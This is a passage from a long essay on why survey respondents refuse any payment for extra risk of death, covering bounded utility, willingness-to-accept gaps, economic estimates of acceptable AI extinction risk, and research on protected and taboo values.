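| 10 percent or more | no sum is enough | none |

Her price for 1 in 100,000 is ordinary, and the last column starts close to the values that US agencies use. Howard's 25-year-old is much the same. His utility function also has a ceiling, and if death has a utility of 0, his present prospects have a utility equal to 89.7 percent of that ceiling.

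This result depends on utility having a ceiling. Many economists assume instead that utility grows with the logarithm of wealth, which has no upper limit. A second woman with a million dollars and logarithmic utility, who also wants 90 dollars for a risk of 1 in 100,000, would accept a 10 percent risk for about 1.7 million dollars and a 50 percent risk for about 8 billion. In an ordinary survey the two women would give the same answers, so a researcher could not tell from their prices for small risks which of them would refuse a large one.

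The argument applies to Dag's kind of refusal but not to Anna's. A person near the ceiling values survival highly, and the woman in the table would pay about 474,000 dollars to remove a 10 percent risk of death. In this model, people who would not accept any sum to bear a risk would also pay a lot to avoid it, so the model does not support a protest zero.

### When money stops replacing safety

Environmental economists reached a similar result by asking how far willingness to accept can exceed willingness to pay. Michael Hanemann argued in 1991 that the gap depends on how easily other goods can take the place of the one a person loses. In the summary that Guria and colleagues give, the gap grows with

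income elasticity of demand ÷ elasticity of substitution

The numerator measures how strongly demand for the good rises with income, and the denominator measures how easily other goods can replace it. A candy bar has many substitutes, so the two prices should be almost equal. If nothing can replace the good, the denominator approaches zero and the gap between the prices can become very large.

Amiran and Hagen (2003), in *Willingness To Pay and Willingness To Accept*, pointed out that the gap can be infinite even when other goods partly replace the lost one, and Hanemann agreed. This depends on which combinations of money and the good a person ranks equally. For the woman in the table, her present position is worth the same as a 95 percent chance of survival with 1.9 million dollars, or a 91 percent chance with 9.1 million. Money replaces safety quite well near her present position, but no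 amount would compensate her for a chance of survival of 90 percent or lower.

### Unlimited wealth and longer lives

Most safety surveys ask about risks far below any plausible cutoff, but the risk of a catastrophe that could kill everyone may not be so low. The economist Charles Jones has applied the same reasoning to artificial intelligence.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, started from the roughly 10 million dollars at which US policymakers value a statistical life. This implies that the average person would pay 100,000 dollars, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. In a March 2025 draft, Jones calculated that the best policy in a central case was to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. For this case, Jones assumed that spending could halve a 1 percent risk of extinction and placed no value on future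 generations.

The multiplication takes a price from small risks and applies it to a much larger one. This does little harm at 1 percent, where it gives 100,000 dollars. The woman in the table would want exactly that much to accept the risk and would pay about 83,000 dollars to remove it. At 10 percent, the multiplication gives a million dollars. That is more than twice what she would pay to remove the risk, and no sum would persuade her to accept it.

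An earlier paper by the same economist deals with acceptance. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposed that AI would raise growth in consumption from 2 to 10 percent a year, but with a one-time probability of killing everybody. Using it is worthwhile only if that probability is below

1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI)

which is the earlier rule with whole futures in place of a payment. The answer depends on a number called γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At 1, utility is logarithmic and has no ceiling, and above 1 it has one. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

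| γ | 10 percent growth | 10 percent growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 3, even infinite consumption is not worth a risk above 2.6 percent. Jones assumes that a year of life is worth six times what an average American consumes in a year. This implies that present consumption already yields 92 percent of the utility that unlimited consumption could, so the highest acceptable risk would be 7.7 percent if living standards would otherwise never change. But ordinary growth will bring people closer to maximum utility even without AI, so AI has less to add and the highest acceptable risk falls by two thirds.

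Poorer people are further from the ceiling, so they have more to gain. Two people with the same tastes can therefore answer an acceptable-risk question differently because one is richer.

Longer life changes the result because extra years do not lose value the way extra dollars do. Suppose AI would extend lives from 100 years to 200, and someone values every year equally. If p is the risk of extinction, she compares (1 − p) × 200 years with 100 years and accepts any risk up to 50 percent. Jones discounts later years, which lowers the cutoff to between 26 and 31 percent for the two higher values of γ. A person with consistent preferences can therefore refuse a 5 percent risk of extinction for any amount of wealth but accept a 25 percent risk for a doubled lifespan. When a survey offers "the benefits of AI" without specifying whether these are cures or higher incomes, an answer of 0 percent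 is hard to interpret, even from someone who has thought it through.

Giving more weight to the future strengthens both results. If AI brings only wealth, the highest acceptable risk falls toward zero, because a longer future is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the highest acceptable risk rises above 90 percent in one of Jones's cases.

### From one life to all lives

These calculations treat extinction as the sum of individual deaths, so a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people feel the chance of extinction is worse, which could justify more caution.

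In *Existential AI risk*, a National Bureau of Economic Research comment on the 2025 paper, Chevalier (2025) doubts the sum for a different reason. She accepts that society should spend far more on the threat, but notes that the usual values of a statistical life come from risks such as car and plane crashes. Using asteroids as a test case, she argues that societies may not be willing to pay the sum of individual values to avoid extinction.

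By a generous estimate, the United States spent $3 billion on asteroid defense, including a successful test in 2022 of pushing an asteroid off course. Chevalier guesses that this cut the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. For a population of 340 million, the spending implies a value of about $750,000 per life, a tenth of the comparable figure in Jones's paper. The estimate is rough, and she lists several adjustments that would raise it, though probably not enough to close the gap.

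In a 2023 Pew survey, 60 percent of Americans wanted NASA to make asteroid defense a top priority, so the low spending did not reflect public indifference. Chevalier suggests that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of individual deaths, or may have trouble judging very small probabilities. Countries may also be leaving the cost to others, because deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. Only the first explanation would mean that the sum is the wrong measure of what people want.

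All of this concerns what a society pays to avoid a risk. How much it would demand to accept one is a separate question, and one person's infinite price does not settle it. Broome's point that a project may be worth doing even if it cannot compensate everybody also applies here.

### Refusals of very small risks

The bounded-utility account is least convincing for surveys about small risks, where refusals are most common. For Dag's refusal at 2 in 10,000 to be correct in this model, his present wealth must give him at least 99.98 percent of the utility that unlimited money could. If he has a million dollars and a utility curve of the same type as the woman's, he should also be willing to give up half his wealth to remove a risk of 2 in 10,000 that he already faces, and a man that averse to risk would hardly ever get into a car.

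Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987), in *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks*, found refusals at this scale. Interviewers at a shopping mall and a hardware store in Greensboro, North Carolina, showed more than 1,500 people a new insecticide or toilet bowl cleaner, both fictitious but with realistic labels. The insecticide cost 10 dollars a bottle and the cleaner 2 dollars. For every 10,000 bottles sold, each product was said to cause two kinds of injury, with 15 cases of each. The injuries included skin poisoning, eye burns and, for households with children under five, child poisoning.

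Respondents first said how much more they would pay for safer versions. The interviewer then asked what discount they would want on a version that caused 16 injuries of each kind instead of 15. If a respondent would not take it even for free, the interviewer asked what payment would persuade them to use it. Most people still refused.

| Product and household | Would not take it at any price | Average sum wanted by the rest, per bottle |
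|---|---|---|
| Insecticide, no young children | 77.2% | $2.86 |
| Insecticide, young children | 68.1% | $3.19 |
| Toilet bowl cleaner, no young children | 61.5% | $5.52 |
| Toilet bowl cleaner, young children | 74.3% | $1.28 |

Insecticide users without young children would have paid an average of 2.05 dollars to remove all 15 inhalation injuries in every 10,000 bottles, and 1.85 dollars to remove all 15 skin poisonings. That averages about 26 cents to prevent one injury of each kind, but more than three quarters would not accept one more of each for any sum. In pretests with an increase of 5 in 10,000, almost everyone refused.

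A limit on the value of money cannot explain these refusals, because the injuries were not deaths and someone with an eye burn can still spend the payment. Since she loses less than her life, the risk above which no payment would be enough is even higher than in the case of death. Concern for children does not explain the refusals either. Insecticide users without young children refused more often than those with them, although the two groups considered different injuries.

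Viscusi and colleagues suspect that people exaggerate any increase over a risk they are used to. Their respondents would also pay far more to eliminate a risk than to reduce it. Insecticide users without young children would pay 34 cents to cut both risks from 10 to 5 in 10,000, and a further $2.41 to cut them to zero. People who answer this way respond more to the kind of change than to its size, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they calculated an infinite price.

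The New Zealand road-safety survey, in which more than 90 of 510 people named no finite sum for a 20 percent rise in risk, was much more careful than surveys that collect hurried answers from shoppers. Interviewers spent 45 to 50 minutes in each person's home. Before the main questions, they went through types of injury, the risks each household member faced and what various sums could buy, and gave people practice with the procedure. The computer chose the first price at random, and neither that price nor the order of the questions noticeably affected the answers.

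The other half of the sample, 501 people, considered the same 20 percent rise but a 50 percent cut. The median household wanted 3,000 New Zealand dollars a year to accept the rise and would have paid 600 for the cut, although the cut was two and a half times as large. About 30 percent of people in each half wanted more than 5,000 dollars a year to accept the rise or would not accept it at all.

Guria and colleagues give 3 in 100,000 as an example of the absolute changes in risk that people find hard to grasp. To be right to refuse any compensation for such a change, a person would need to have at least 99.997 percent of the utility that money could ever give. Guria and colleagues also reject Hanemann's explanation for gaps of the size they found, because it would require "phenomenally implausible" values of the two elasticities. A 1994 experiment gives his explanation some support, since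 repeated trading eliminated the gap between the two prices for a candy bar but not for a small risk of food poisoning from a sandwich. But other experiments have found lasting gaps even for goods as easy to replace as coffee mugs.

Their own explanation, that people weigh losses more heavily than gains, can make a price three or four times higher but cannot easily make it infinite. They suggest another influence that might go further. Someone deciding what to pay for safety may think mainly about how unlikely an accident is. When she considers taking money for more danger, she may imagine how she would feel if she accepted it and the accident happened. That thought could raise her price a lot, and if she believes it is wrong to take the money at all, she will have no price, however small the risk.

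## The case that refusals express moral rules

Someone who thinks it is wrong to take money for putting herself in danger is following a rule about what she may do. Such a rule can explain a refusal like Dag's.

People also refuse to put a price on some ordinary objects. In 2005 the psychologists Peter McGraw and Philip Tetlock told people about John, who wanted to sell a ballpoint pen that someone had given him. Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues (2018) recount in *Taboo trade-off aversion* that people found the sale most distressing when the story presented the pen as a token of thanks for helping a fellow student, and that a relatively high share of them then refused to say what a buyer should pay. They can hardly have thought that the pen was worth more than any sum of money, so they were objecting to the sale of a thank-you present.

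### Rules about one's own actions

Psychologists took the term "protected value" from Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*. The two researchers proposed that such values come from deontological rules, which say what a person may or may not do whatever the results. People who hold them care about their own part in a transaction as well as about its consequences. If so, protected values should have several other properties besides resistance to trade-offs:

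- The amount of harm matters little. Destroying a small forest is about as bad as destroying a large one.
- Taking part matters in itself, even if it changes nothing.
- The rule is a moral obligation, which binds people who disagree with it.
- The thought of making the trade causes anger.
- Holders deny that the trade is necessary, for example by persuading themselves that nobody really needs the benefit.

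In one of their questions about taking part, a company does something the respondent objects to, and she can buy the last share in a special offer of its stock. If she doesn't, another buyer will, and her decision has no effect on the price. A person who cared only about results would see no harm in buying the share, but people with protected values tended to say that buying it was wrong.

Lim and Baron tested the account in 1996 on about 230 students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States. They listed 20 actions, such as exporting toxic waste to poorer countries, logging ancient forests and letting people sell their organs. For each one, students could say that they did not oppose it, that it should not be allowed "unless the benefits are great enough", or that it should not be allowed "under any circumstances". Lim and Baron defined the last answer as expressing a protected value.

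Students gave that answer 54.5 percent of the time. The researchers had picked the actions after a pilot study to provoke such answers, so the figure doesn't mean that people protect half of what they care about. The overall rates were similar in the three countries, but the rates for some actions differed. In each country, 78 to 82 percent of students would never allow the export of toxic waste, but the share who would never allow the sale of organs was 30 percent in Malaysia and 58 percent in Singapore.

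The students then agreed or disagreed with statements about each action. The table gives the share who agreed, averaged over the 20 actions. The last line is a rating from 1 to 7.

| Statement | Not opposed | Opposed unless benefits are great | Opposed under any circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is worse if twice as many people do it | 43% | 50% | 36% |
| Owning an investment in a company or government that does it is wrong | 34% | 51% | 84% |
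| It would be wrong even where everyone approved | 40% | 62% | 87% |
| People must try to stop it, whether or not they think so | 36% | 58% | 83% |
| Those who say anyone needs to do it are only being selfish | 60% | 60% | 85% |
| Thinking about it makes me angry | 3.29 | 3.25 | 4.29 |

The first line is the best evidence that protected values are more than strong opinions. If they were only strong opinions, the people who hold them should have been the most troubled by a doubling of the number of offenders, but they were the least troubled. The difference is modest, though, and half of the ordinary opponents also did not think that doubling made things worse. Survey respondents often neglect numbers, whether or not they have a moral rule.

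Lim and Baron also checked whether people were posturing, as a negotiator does when she calls a demand non-negotiable. They asked whether it was all right to exaggerate one's opposition in public. Half of those with a protected value thought so, compared with 43 percent of the ordinary opponents, but on nine of the 20 actions the ordinary opponents were more likely to think so. Most refusals were therefore probably not a bargaining move.

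None of the 20 actions involved accepting a small extra risk of death for money. The closest was selling organs, which fewer than half of the Malaysian and American students ruled out entirely. These results apply to Dag only if he thinks about his own safety the way the students thought about reefs and toxic waste.

If protected values are rules about actions, people who hold them should object more to causing a harm than to letting it happen. Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, found this in three experiments. For example, people with a protected value for species were especially unwilling to destroy one species to save several others. A similar attitude could help explain why questions about compensation produce so many refusals, since a person who takes money to accept more danger helps bring it about, while one who declines to buy a safety device leaves things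 as they were.

However, Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, found that people with protected values felt bound more by a duty to act than by a ban on acting. Both kinds of rule make people refuse trades, but in different situations. A ban on acting stops someone from selling her safety, whereas a duty to act might make her agree to pay any price to protect her children, as Björn does for his own treatment.

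There is also evidence that some answers about money are judgements about conduct. In a review of survey methods, *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, Baron (1997) noted that people value a good differently depending on whether human action or nature has reduced it, even though the loss is the same. The difference makes sense if people are partly answering a question about blame.

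### Taboo and tragic trade-offs

Philip Tetlock and his colleagues call a value sacred if a moral community, rather than an individual, treats it as having "infinite or transcendental significance", so that even comparing it with ordinary goods is an offense. They distinguish three kinds of trade-off. A routine trade-off is between two ordinary goods, such as a higher salary and a shorter commute. A taboo trade-off is between something sacred, such as a life, and something ordinary, such as money. A tragic trade-off is between two sacred things, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients.

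Chorus and colleagues give an everyday example of a taboo trade-off. You live half an hour from a friend, and you would gladly pay 20 euros to avoid the hour's travel there and back. Your friend suggests that you stay at home and pay her 20 euros to come to you. The offer is fair by your own valuation, but most people would be offended by it.

In experiments that Tetlock and colleagues published in 2000, people reacted with moral outrage to merely reading about taboo trade-offs, such as buying US citizenship. Afterwards they were more inclined to volunteer for a good cause, which Tetlock interprets as an attempt to cleanse themselves. A 2016 study by Stikvoort and colleagues found the same effect with real money. People who had faced a choice between helping to preserve a forest and buying designer furniture later gave more to an environmental cause than people who had not.

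In the best-known of the experiments from 2000, participants judged a hospital administrator. In one version of the story, he could either spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or use the money for the hospital's other needs. In another, he could save only one of two sick boys. Before judging him, participants also learned which option he chose and whether he found the decision easy or thought about it for a long time.

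Hanselmann and Tanner (2008), in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, summarize findings that participants approved of a decision-maker who found it easy to choose between a life and money and hard to choose between two lives. They disapproved of one who found the first choice hard and the second easy. Participants also judged an administrator more harshly if he thought for a long time about whether to pay for a transplant, even if he paid in the end.

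A survey respondent who is asked how much money she would accept to bear a higher risk of death is in much the same position as the administrator. If she deliberates and answers 40,000 dollars, she has shown that she is willing to consider such offers. A quick "no amount" avoids showing this. Analysts who treat fast answers as careless might therefore discard some respondents who answered fast because they regarded the matter as settled.

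Hanselmann and Tanner tested whether people find their own taboo decisions easy. In the first of two experiments, 84 students in Zurich each made a taboo, a tragic and a routine choice. In one taboo choice, they were in charge of a village that had suffered a severe flood and had to spend a large part of the budget on either flood protection or a facelift for the village square. In one of the tragic choices, the head of a company could afford either safer factories or less pollution, and in the routine choice they picked between two job offers. In the second experiment, 130 students made two choices each. The figures are average ratings, and higher numbers mean more difficulty or distress.

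| Choice | Difficulty, first experiment (1–7) | Negative feelings, first experiment (1–7) | Difficulty, second experiment (1–7) | Negative feelings, second experiment (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 2.89 | 2.90 | 3.77 | 1.86 |
| Taboo | 2.34 | 3.28 | 3.11 | 2.07 |
| Tragic | 5.25 | 4.75 | 4.64 | 2.74 |

People found taboo choices easier than routine ones but somewhat more unpleasant, although in the second experiment the difference in unpleasantness could have been due to chance. Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin (2007), in *What's bad is easy*, similarly found that respondents disliked questions about taboo values but found them easy to answer. They used several types of question, including what people would accept as compensation.

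Hanselmann and Tanner suggest that a sacred value works as a shortcut, since one reason is enough to decide. But a choice is also easy when one option is far better than the other, which may explain the responses to the flooded village. On a scale from 1 (clearly for flood protection) to 7 (clearly for the square), the average answer in the first experiment was 1.26. The choice between job offers was closer. Someone who valued safety highly but would trade it for a large enough benefit would find the village decision easy too. It would be more informative to measure how people feel as the benefits on the other side grow, because those willing to trade should start to hesitate at some point, unlike those following a rule.

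### A penalty for exchanging lives for money

Economists who run choice experiments usually assume that each feature of an option adds to or subtracts from its value, so that enough of one can always make up for another. Chorus and colleagues added a term for the exchange itself. For a choice between two health policies, each with a change in deaths and a change in insurance premiums, the value V of a policy becomes

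V = a × (change in deaths) + b × (change in premium) + t × I

Here a and b are the weights people give to deaths and to money, and both should be negative. I equals 1 if the policy has more deaths and a lower premium than the alternative, and 0 otherwise. The penalty t should be negative if people dislike accepting more deaths for a lower premium. It applies only in that direction, because paying more to save lives breaks no taboo.

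In *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors* (2025), Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues applied the model to two Dutch surveys. In the main one, 708 people each made 14 choices between policies on which medicines the basic insurance package should cover. The researchers estimated two penalties. The larger applied to policies that cut premiums below today's level but led to more deaths. The smaller applied to policies under which both deaths and premiums rose, but premiums rose less than under the alternative.

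| | Standard model | Model with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of 1,000 more deaths | −0.0399 | −0.0268 |
| Weight of 1 euro more a month | −0.0202 | −0.0467 |
| Penalty, premium below today's | – | −0.9458 |
| Penalty, premium above today's | – | −0.4308 |
| Willingness to pay to save 1,000 lives | €1.98 a month | €0.57 a month |
| Willingness to pay to avoid the exchange | – | €20.26 or €9.23 a month |

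The researchers give the example of a choice between two policies. Policy A lowers the premium by 5 euros a month and causes 5,000 more deaths. Policy B raises it by 15 euros and prevents 10,000 deaths. With the weights in the right-hand column but no penalty, A scores 0.10 and B scores −0.43, and the model predicts that 63 percent of people would choose A. The penalty lowers A's score to −0.85, and the model then predicts that 60 percent would choose B.

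The standard model does not account for the aversion separately, so it counts it as concern about deaths. This makes its estimate of the value of a life about three and a half times as high as the estimate from the model with penalties. If the model with penalties is right, the values of life recorded in earlier surveys partly reflected people's dislike of being asked to trade lives for benefits.

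The penalty is also the same size whether the cheaper policy leads to one death or ten thousand, which fits Baron and Spranca's prediction about quantity. It is equivalent to about 35,000 deaths, a figure that reflects how little weight respondents gave to the number of deaths as much as it reflects the strength of the taboo.

The analysis sorted people into three groups. The group most sensitive to deaths, 31 percent of the sample, would have paid 38 euros a month to avoid the worse kind of exchange, while the most cost-conscious group, 17 percent of the sample, would have paid 7 euros. Compared with the largest group, the people most averse to the exchange were less often religious and more likely to feel an obligation to care for the vulnerable, so the taboo does not depend on religious belief.

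There are reasons for caution. When Smeele and colleagues sorted people into groups, they set a group's penalty to zero if it came out significantly positive, meaning that its members seemed drawn to the exchange. They attributed such results to inattention, noise or indifference to the moral issue. The grouping method could therefore detect aversion to the exchange but not attraction to it. In the second survey, which asked 691 people about policies to make more donor organs usable, the sample as a whole showed no significant penalty. Only one group, with 16 percent of respondents, showed a penalty, and the evidence for it was weak. These people responded to the number of deaths and hardly at all to cost. The usual formula gives them a negative willingness to pay for saving lives, which makes no sense.

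A later survey tested whether people overstate this aversion when the costs are hypothetical. Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2026), in *Do we say what we do?*, gave some of their 651 respondents a text urging them to choose as if the costs were real. Those respondents would pay less than the others to save lives, but on average they would pay as much to avoid the taboo exchange. Religious respondents were an exception, because they would pay more than others to avoid it without the text but not with it.

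The model describes reluctance better than refusal. Someone who would pay 20 euros a month to avoid an exchange will accept it if the saving is large enough, but a person with a protected value says no saving would be enough. The researchers acknowledge that such people may follow rules that this type of model cannot represent, and that a willingness to pay calculated for them may be meaningless. In the equation, a true refuser has an infinite penalty, which is equivalent to Dag's infinite bid.

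### Goods that people value by not pricing them

Some philosophers think it is right to refuse to price certain things. Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people value things in different ways. They use a tool, love a child and respect a stranger, and each attitude comes with its own rules about how to treat what is valued. Buying and selling suits things that people merely use. In a passage quoted in Baron and Leshner's *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Anderson objects that cost-benefit analysis overlooks "norms that prohibit certain tradeoffs" between higher and lower goods. On this view, a person who won't put a dollar figure on an eagle has answered correctly, because a figure would misdescribe how she values it.

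Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), calls two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. One sign of incommensurability is that a small improvement in one option does not settle the choice. If two careers were exactly equal in value, an extra 100 dollars a year in one would settle the choice, but often it doesn't.

Raz also argues that refusing certain exchanges is part of what it means to have certain relationships. Many people would feel insulted if they were offered a large sum to spend a month away from their spouse, yet they might accept a well-paid job that takes them away for just as long. They see no contradiction, because the job is a reason to travel, while the offer puts a price on the marriage.

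The example helps answer a common objection to people like Dag, that they already accept risks for convenience every day by driving. If Raz is right, someone can consistently take a risk for the sake of something else but refuse to take the same risk for money. The argument is more convincing for relationships such as marriage than for danger, however. Charging a friend for your company undermines the friendship, but a miner who takes extra pay for working underground does not value his life less than other people do.

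Mark Sagoff, in *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), distinguishes what people want as consumers from what they think is right as citizens. He asked his students about a plan by Disney to build a ski resort in a wild valley in California. Few wanted to visit the valley as it was, and many would have paid to use the resort, yet nearly all opposed building it. Sagoff thinks economists are wrong to treat such a citizen's judgement as a consumer's want and try to measure its strength in dollars. A person who refuses to pay to save the eagle may be rejecting the role of customer, having already decided as a citizen that the eagle should be protected.

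Sagoff's distinction fits public programs better than private purchases. Anna has a citizen's opinion about who should fund her treatment, but the treatment would lower only her own risk, and it is not odd to ask a patient what she would spend on her health.

Chorus and colleagues adapt an example from Harel and Porat (2011) in which a government spends up to two million euros on dikes for each life saved, and also accepts torturing a suspected terrorist if that would save a life. If money, lives and torture all had values on a single scale, the government should also be willing to torture someone to prevent two million euros' worth of property damage. Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion. One can avoid it by denying that torture is ever acceptable, or by giving up the single scale.

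### Budgets and hidden prices

The critics reply that people have to make the trade. Baron and Leshner point out that nobody can spend everything on saving lives, on forests or on any other single thing. Like Broome, they object that a person who placed infinite value on something would decide the outcome alone, and that if two people's infinite values conflicted, the analysis could not reach a decision. They add that a person who says she would never trade life for money may cross a street to pick up a large check, and may live in a country that does not spend enough to vaccinate every child.

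Spending decisions also imply a value for preventing a death, even when nobody has stated one. Suppose a highway agency refuses on principle to put a value on lives. It spends 40 million dollars on a junction to prevent five deaths, and turns down a scheme elsewhere that would prevent five deaths for 60 million. If nothing else distinguishes the two schemes, the agency has acted as though preventing a death were worth at least 8 million dollars and less than 12 million. Next year it may reject a scheme that costs 3 million per death prevented because nobody has compared the two decisions, and people will die who could have been saved for less than the agency spent on others. Critics regard these deaths as the real harm of refusing to name a figure.

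Defenders can accept the arithmetic but deny that it reveals how much the agency values a life. They can argue that the agency's choices show what it could afford, and that a family that cannot pay for an operation has not put a price on the patient. Baron and Leshner grant that people who break their own rules may regret doing so and still hold those rules.

The budget argument is stronger against duties to act than against bans. Saving lives costs money, so no one with a limited budget can follow a duty to save everyone at any cost. But Dag can refuse every payment for extra danger for the rest of his life and lose only the payments he turns down. If protected values are mostly bans, as Ritov and Baron's results suggest, the critics have not shown that Dag's rule is impossible to follow. If they are mostly duties to act, as Tanner and Medin found, the objection is much stronger.

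Bans can harm people when others impose them. In *Value Analysis of Political Behavior*, Baron (2003) asked people about practices such as cloning and drugs that improve children's performance at school. In 22 percent of cases they favored a ban even if allowing the practice would have better consequences and almost everyone in the country wanted it. Baron calls such values strong opinions weakly held, because in other experiments many people who held them gave way when challenged. That doesn't settle whether the rule was mistaken, but it raises the question of why one person's refusal should bind people who would gladly make the trade.

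A rule against causing harm can increase deaths as well as spending. In an experiment by Ritov and Baron that Baron describes, people imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would remove that risk but might itself kill some children. Most people would not accept a vaccine risk close to 9 in 10,000, and among those who were reluctant, the highest acceptable risk averaged about 5 in 10,000. A parent with that limit would refuse a vaccine that killed 7 in 10,000, leaving the child with the higher risk from the flu. Some reluctant participants explained that they would be responsible for a death from the vaccine, and less so for a death from the flu.

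## Whether refusals hold when the question changes

One way to find out why people refuse is to ask them again with something changed. Dag would take no payment for a rise of 2 in 10,000 in his risk of dying. An interviewer could ask him about a rise of 2 in 10 billion, offer a thousand times as much money, or describe the same offer in different words. His response should depend on why he refused.

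| Why he refused | Far smaller risk | Far larger payment | Same facts, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| He answered carelessly or was bluffing | may accept | may accept | may accept |
| His price is unlimited for a risk this large | accepts | refuses | refuses |
| He follows an absolute moral rule | refuses | refuses | refuses |

If Dag stops refusing, he may have answered too quickly the first time. Or he may have a rule with a threshold, such as never taking money for a risk big enough to worry about. The interviewer may also have worn him down or misled him with the new wording, in which case his first answer was better.

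### Asking for exceptions

Baron and Leshner suspected that many protected values are hasty generalizations. People may say that nothing could justify destroying a rainforest without thinking of benefits such as a cure for malaria. In the first of seven experiments, an interviewer read 13 actions to 50 students in Philadelphia and asked whether each could be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. In 57 percent of their answers, the students said it never could. The share ranged from 28 percent for eating tuna caught by boats that kill many dolphins to 90 percent for a company dumping its trash in a river.

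The interviewer then asked the students to think of benefits that would make these actions acceptable. They did so for about half of their "never" answers but withdrew only one in ten.

Respondents may have thought their exceptions too far-fetched to matter. The next experiment tested this with a web questionnaire given to 50 people. They could tick that great enough benefits were imaginable but did not occur in the real world, or that such cases did occur but people could not recognize them. They chose one of these options only 13.5 percent of the time. In 38 percent of cases they ticked that they could not imagine any situation in which the action was acceptable, so most of these refusals were not simplified versions of a more qualified view.

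In a later experiment, people judged eight actions, such as causing the extinction of fish species, and some of them then tried to think of exceptions for four. On those four, the share of protected values fell from 48 to 34 percent. On the other four, which nobody challenged, it stayed at 46 or 47 percent, so thinking of exceptions in one area did not make people more flexible in others.

Across the groups that looked for exceptions, people found one for 33 of the 51 values they had protected, and gave up the protected value in 17 of those cases. In 20 of the 33, the exception exchanged like for like, such as destroying some species to save more. Earlier survey questions had described such exchanges and may have suggested them. The exceptions show that people overstate their rules when they say that no benefit could ever be enough, but not that they would accept money. Dag, for example,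 could agree to run a risk to save two other lives and still refuse every payment.

Baron and Leshner also tested conflicts between protected values. People imagined that they were president and had to cut one of two programs, such as famine relief or the protection of endangered species. When people held protected values about both programs, they still said in two thirds of cases that it would not be immoral to cut either one. However, in 23 percent of these cases they said that such choices can always be avoided, compared with 12 percent when they held protected values about neither program. Some people may therefore hold absolute values partly because they doubt that they will ever have to choose between them.

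### Smaller risks and smaller harms

If no benefit can make up for a harm, no benefit can make up for a 1 in 10 million chance of it either, because a ten-millionth of infinity is still infinite. Baron and Leshner tested whether people follow this logic. They asked 49 people to imagine being US officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The benefits ranged from cheaper wheat in the United States to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. The harms included a stomach ache or death for one in every million people who ate the wheat, and the extinction of wild species.

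For each pairing of a harm and a benefit, people rated the wheat at 16 combinations of probabilities. On the next screen they said whether the wheat would be acceptable if the harm was unlikely enough. Baron and Leshner counted a protected value when people answered that the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm, or was unacceptable even then. The table gives the share of cases in which people approved the wheat when the benefit was certain.

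| Chance of the harm | No protected value | Protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 85.5% | 43.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72.4% | 28.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50.6% | 9.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 33.7% | 7.5% |

In 43 percent of the protected cases, people approved a tiny chance of harm and said a moment later that no harm was acceptable. Baron and Leshner suggest that people may treat very small probabilities as zero. That would be a mistake in a policy that officials apply repeatedly, because ten million such approvals would cause the harm once on average. It would be less of a mistake for a person making one choice about her own safety. Accepting small risks and refusing large ones also makes sense if the benefit can do only so much good, as in Howard's model of the black pill.

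In the other 57 percent of protected cases, people still refused when the risk was 1 in 10 million. They may have been following an absolute rule about something other than the harm. People declared a protected value in 11 percent of the cases about a one-in-a-million risk of a stomach ache, and hardly anyone would consider avoiding a stomach ache sacred. Some of these people probably objected to genetic engineering itself, since 4 percent of all responses were that the wheat was unacceptable even if it did no harm.

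The last of the seven experiments varied both the amount and the probability of harm. The 52 participants said whether they would allow a risk of 1, 5, 25 or 125 instances of each of ten harms, such as the loss of an unrecorded Native American language or a ten-year-old working 60 hours a week in a factory. People with protected values accepted a 1 in 10 million chance of a single instance more than half of the time. The number of instances also affected their answers about as much as it did for values they had not protected, although Baron and Spranca had expected it to matter little.

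There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. First, the questionnaire listed the risks from smallest to largest, and the program did not let anyone give a higher rating to a worse case, so someone who varied her ratings at random would have looked sensitive to probability and amount. Second, the order of the two parts affected the answers. People with protected values accepted the harm 36 percent of the time if they rated the risks first, but only 18 percent if they had already stated their values. Having said "never", they may have wanted to be consistent, so a refusal can persist after a follow-up question because the person has committed herself to it in front of a researcher.

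Surveys about prices include weaker versions of the same tests. In the North Carolina survey about household products, almost everyone in the pretests refused to accept the extra risk at any price. In the main survey the extra risk was five times smaller, and fewer people refused it, though most still did. In the New Zealand road-safety survey, the people who named no finite sum had first turned down larger and larger savings. They would have done so whether they were following a moral rule or had an unlimited price. To tell the two apart, the interviewers would have had to offer the same people a much smaller rise in risk.

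### Naming a limit or going down a list

Simply listing amounts can affect people's answers. Bartels and Medin (2007), in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, gave 74 students three dilemmas in one of two formats. In one dilemma, opening a dam for a month each year would save 20 species of fish but wipe out some species downstream. Half of the students read that 2 species would be lost, then named the largest loss at which they would still open the dam. The other half said whether they would open it at each of five losses: 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 species.

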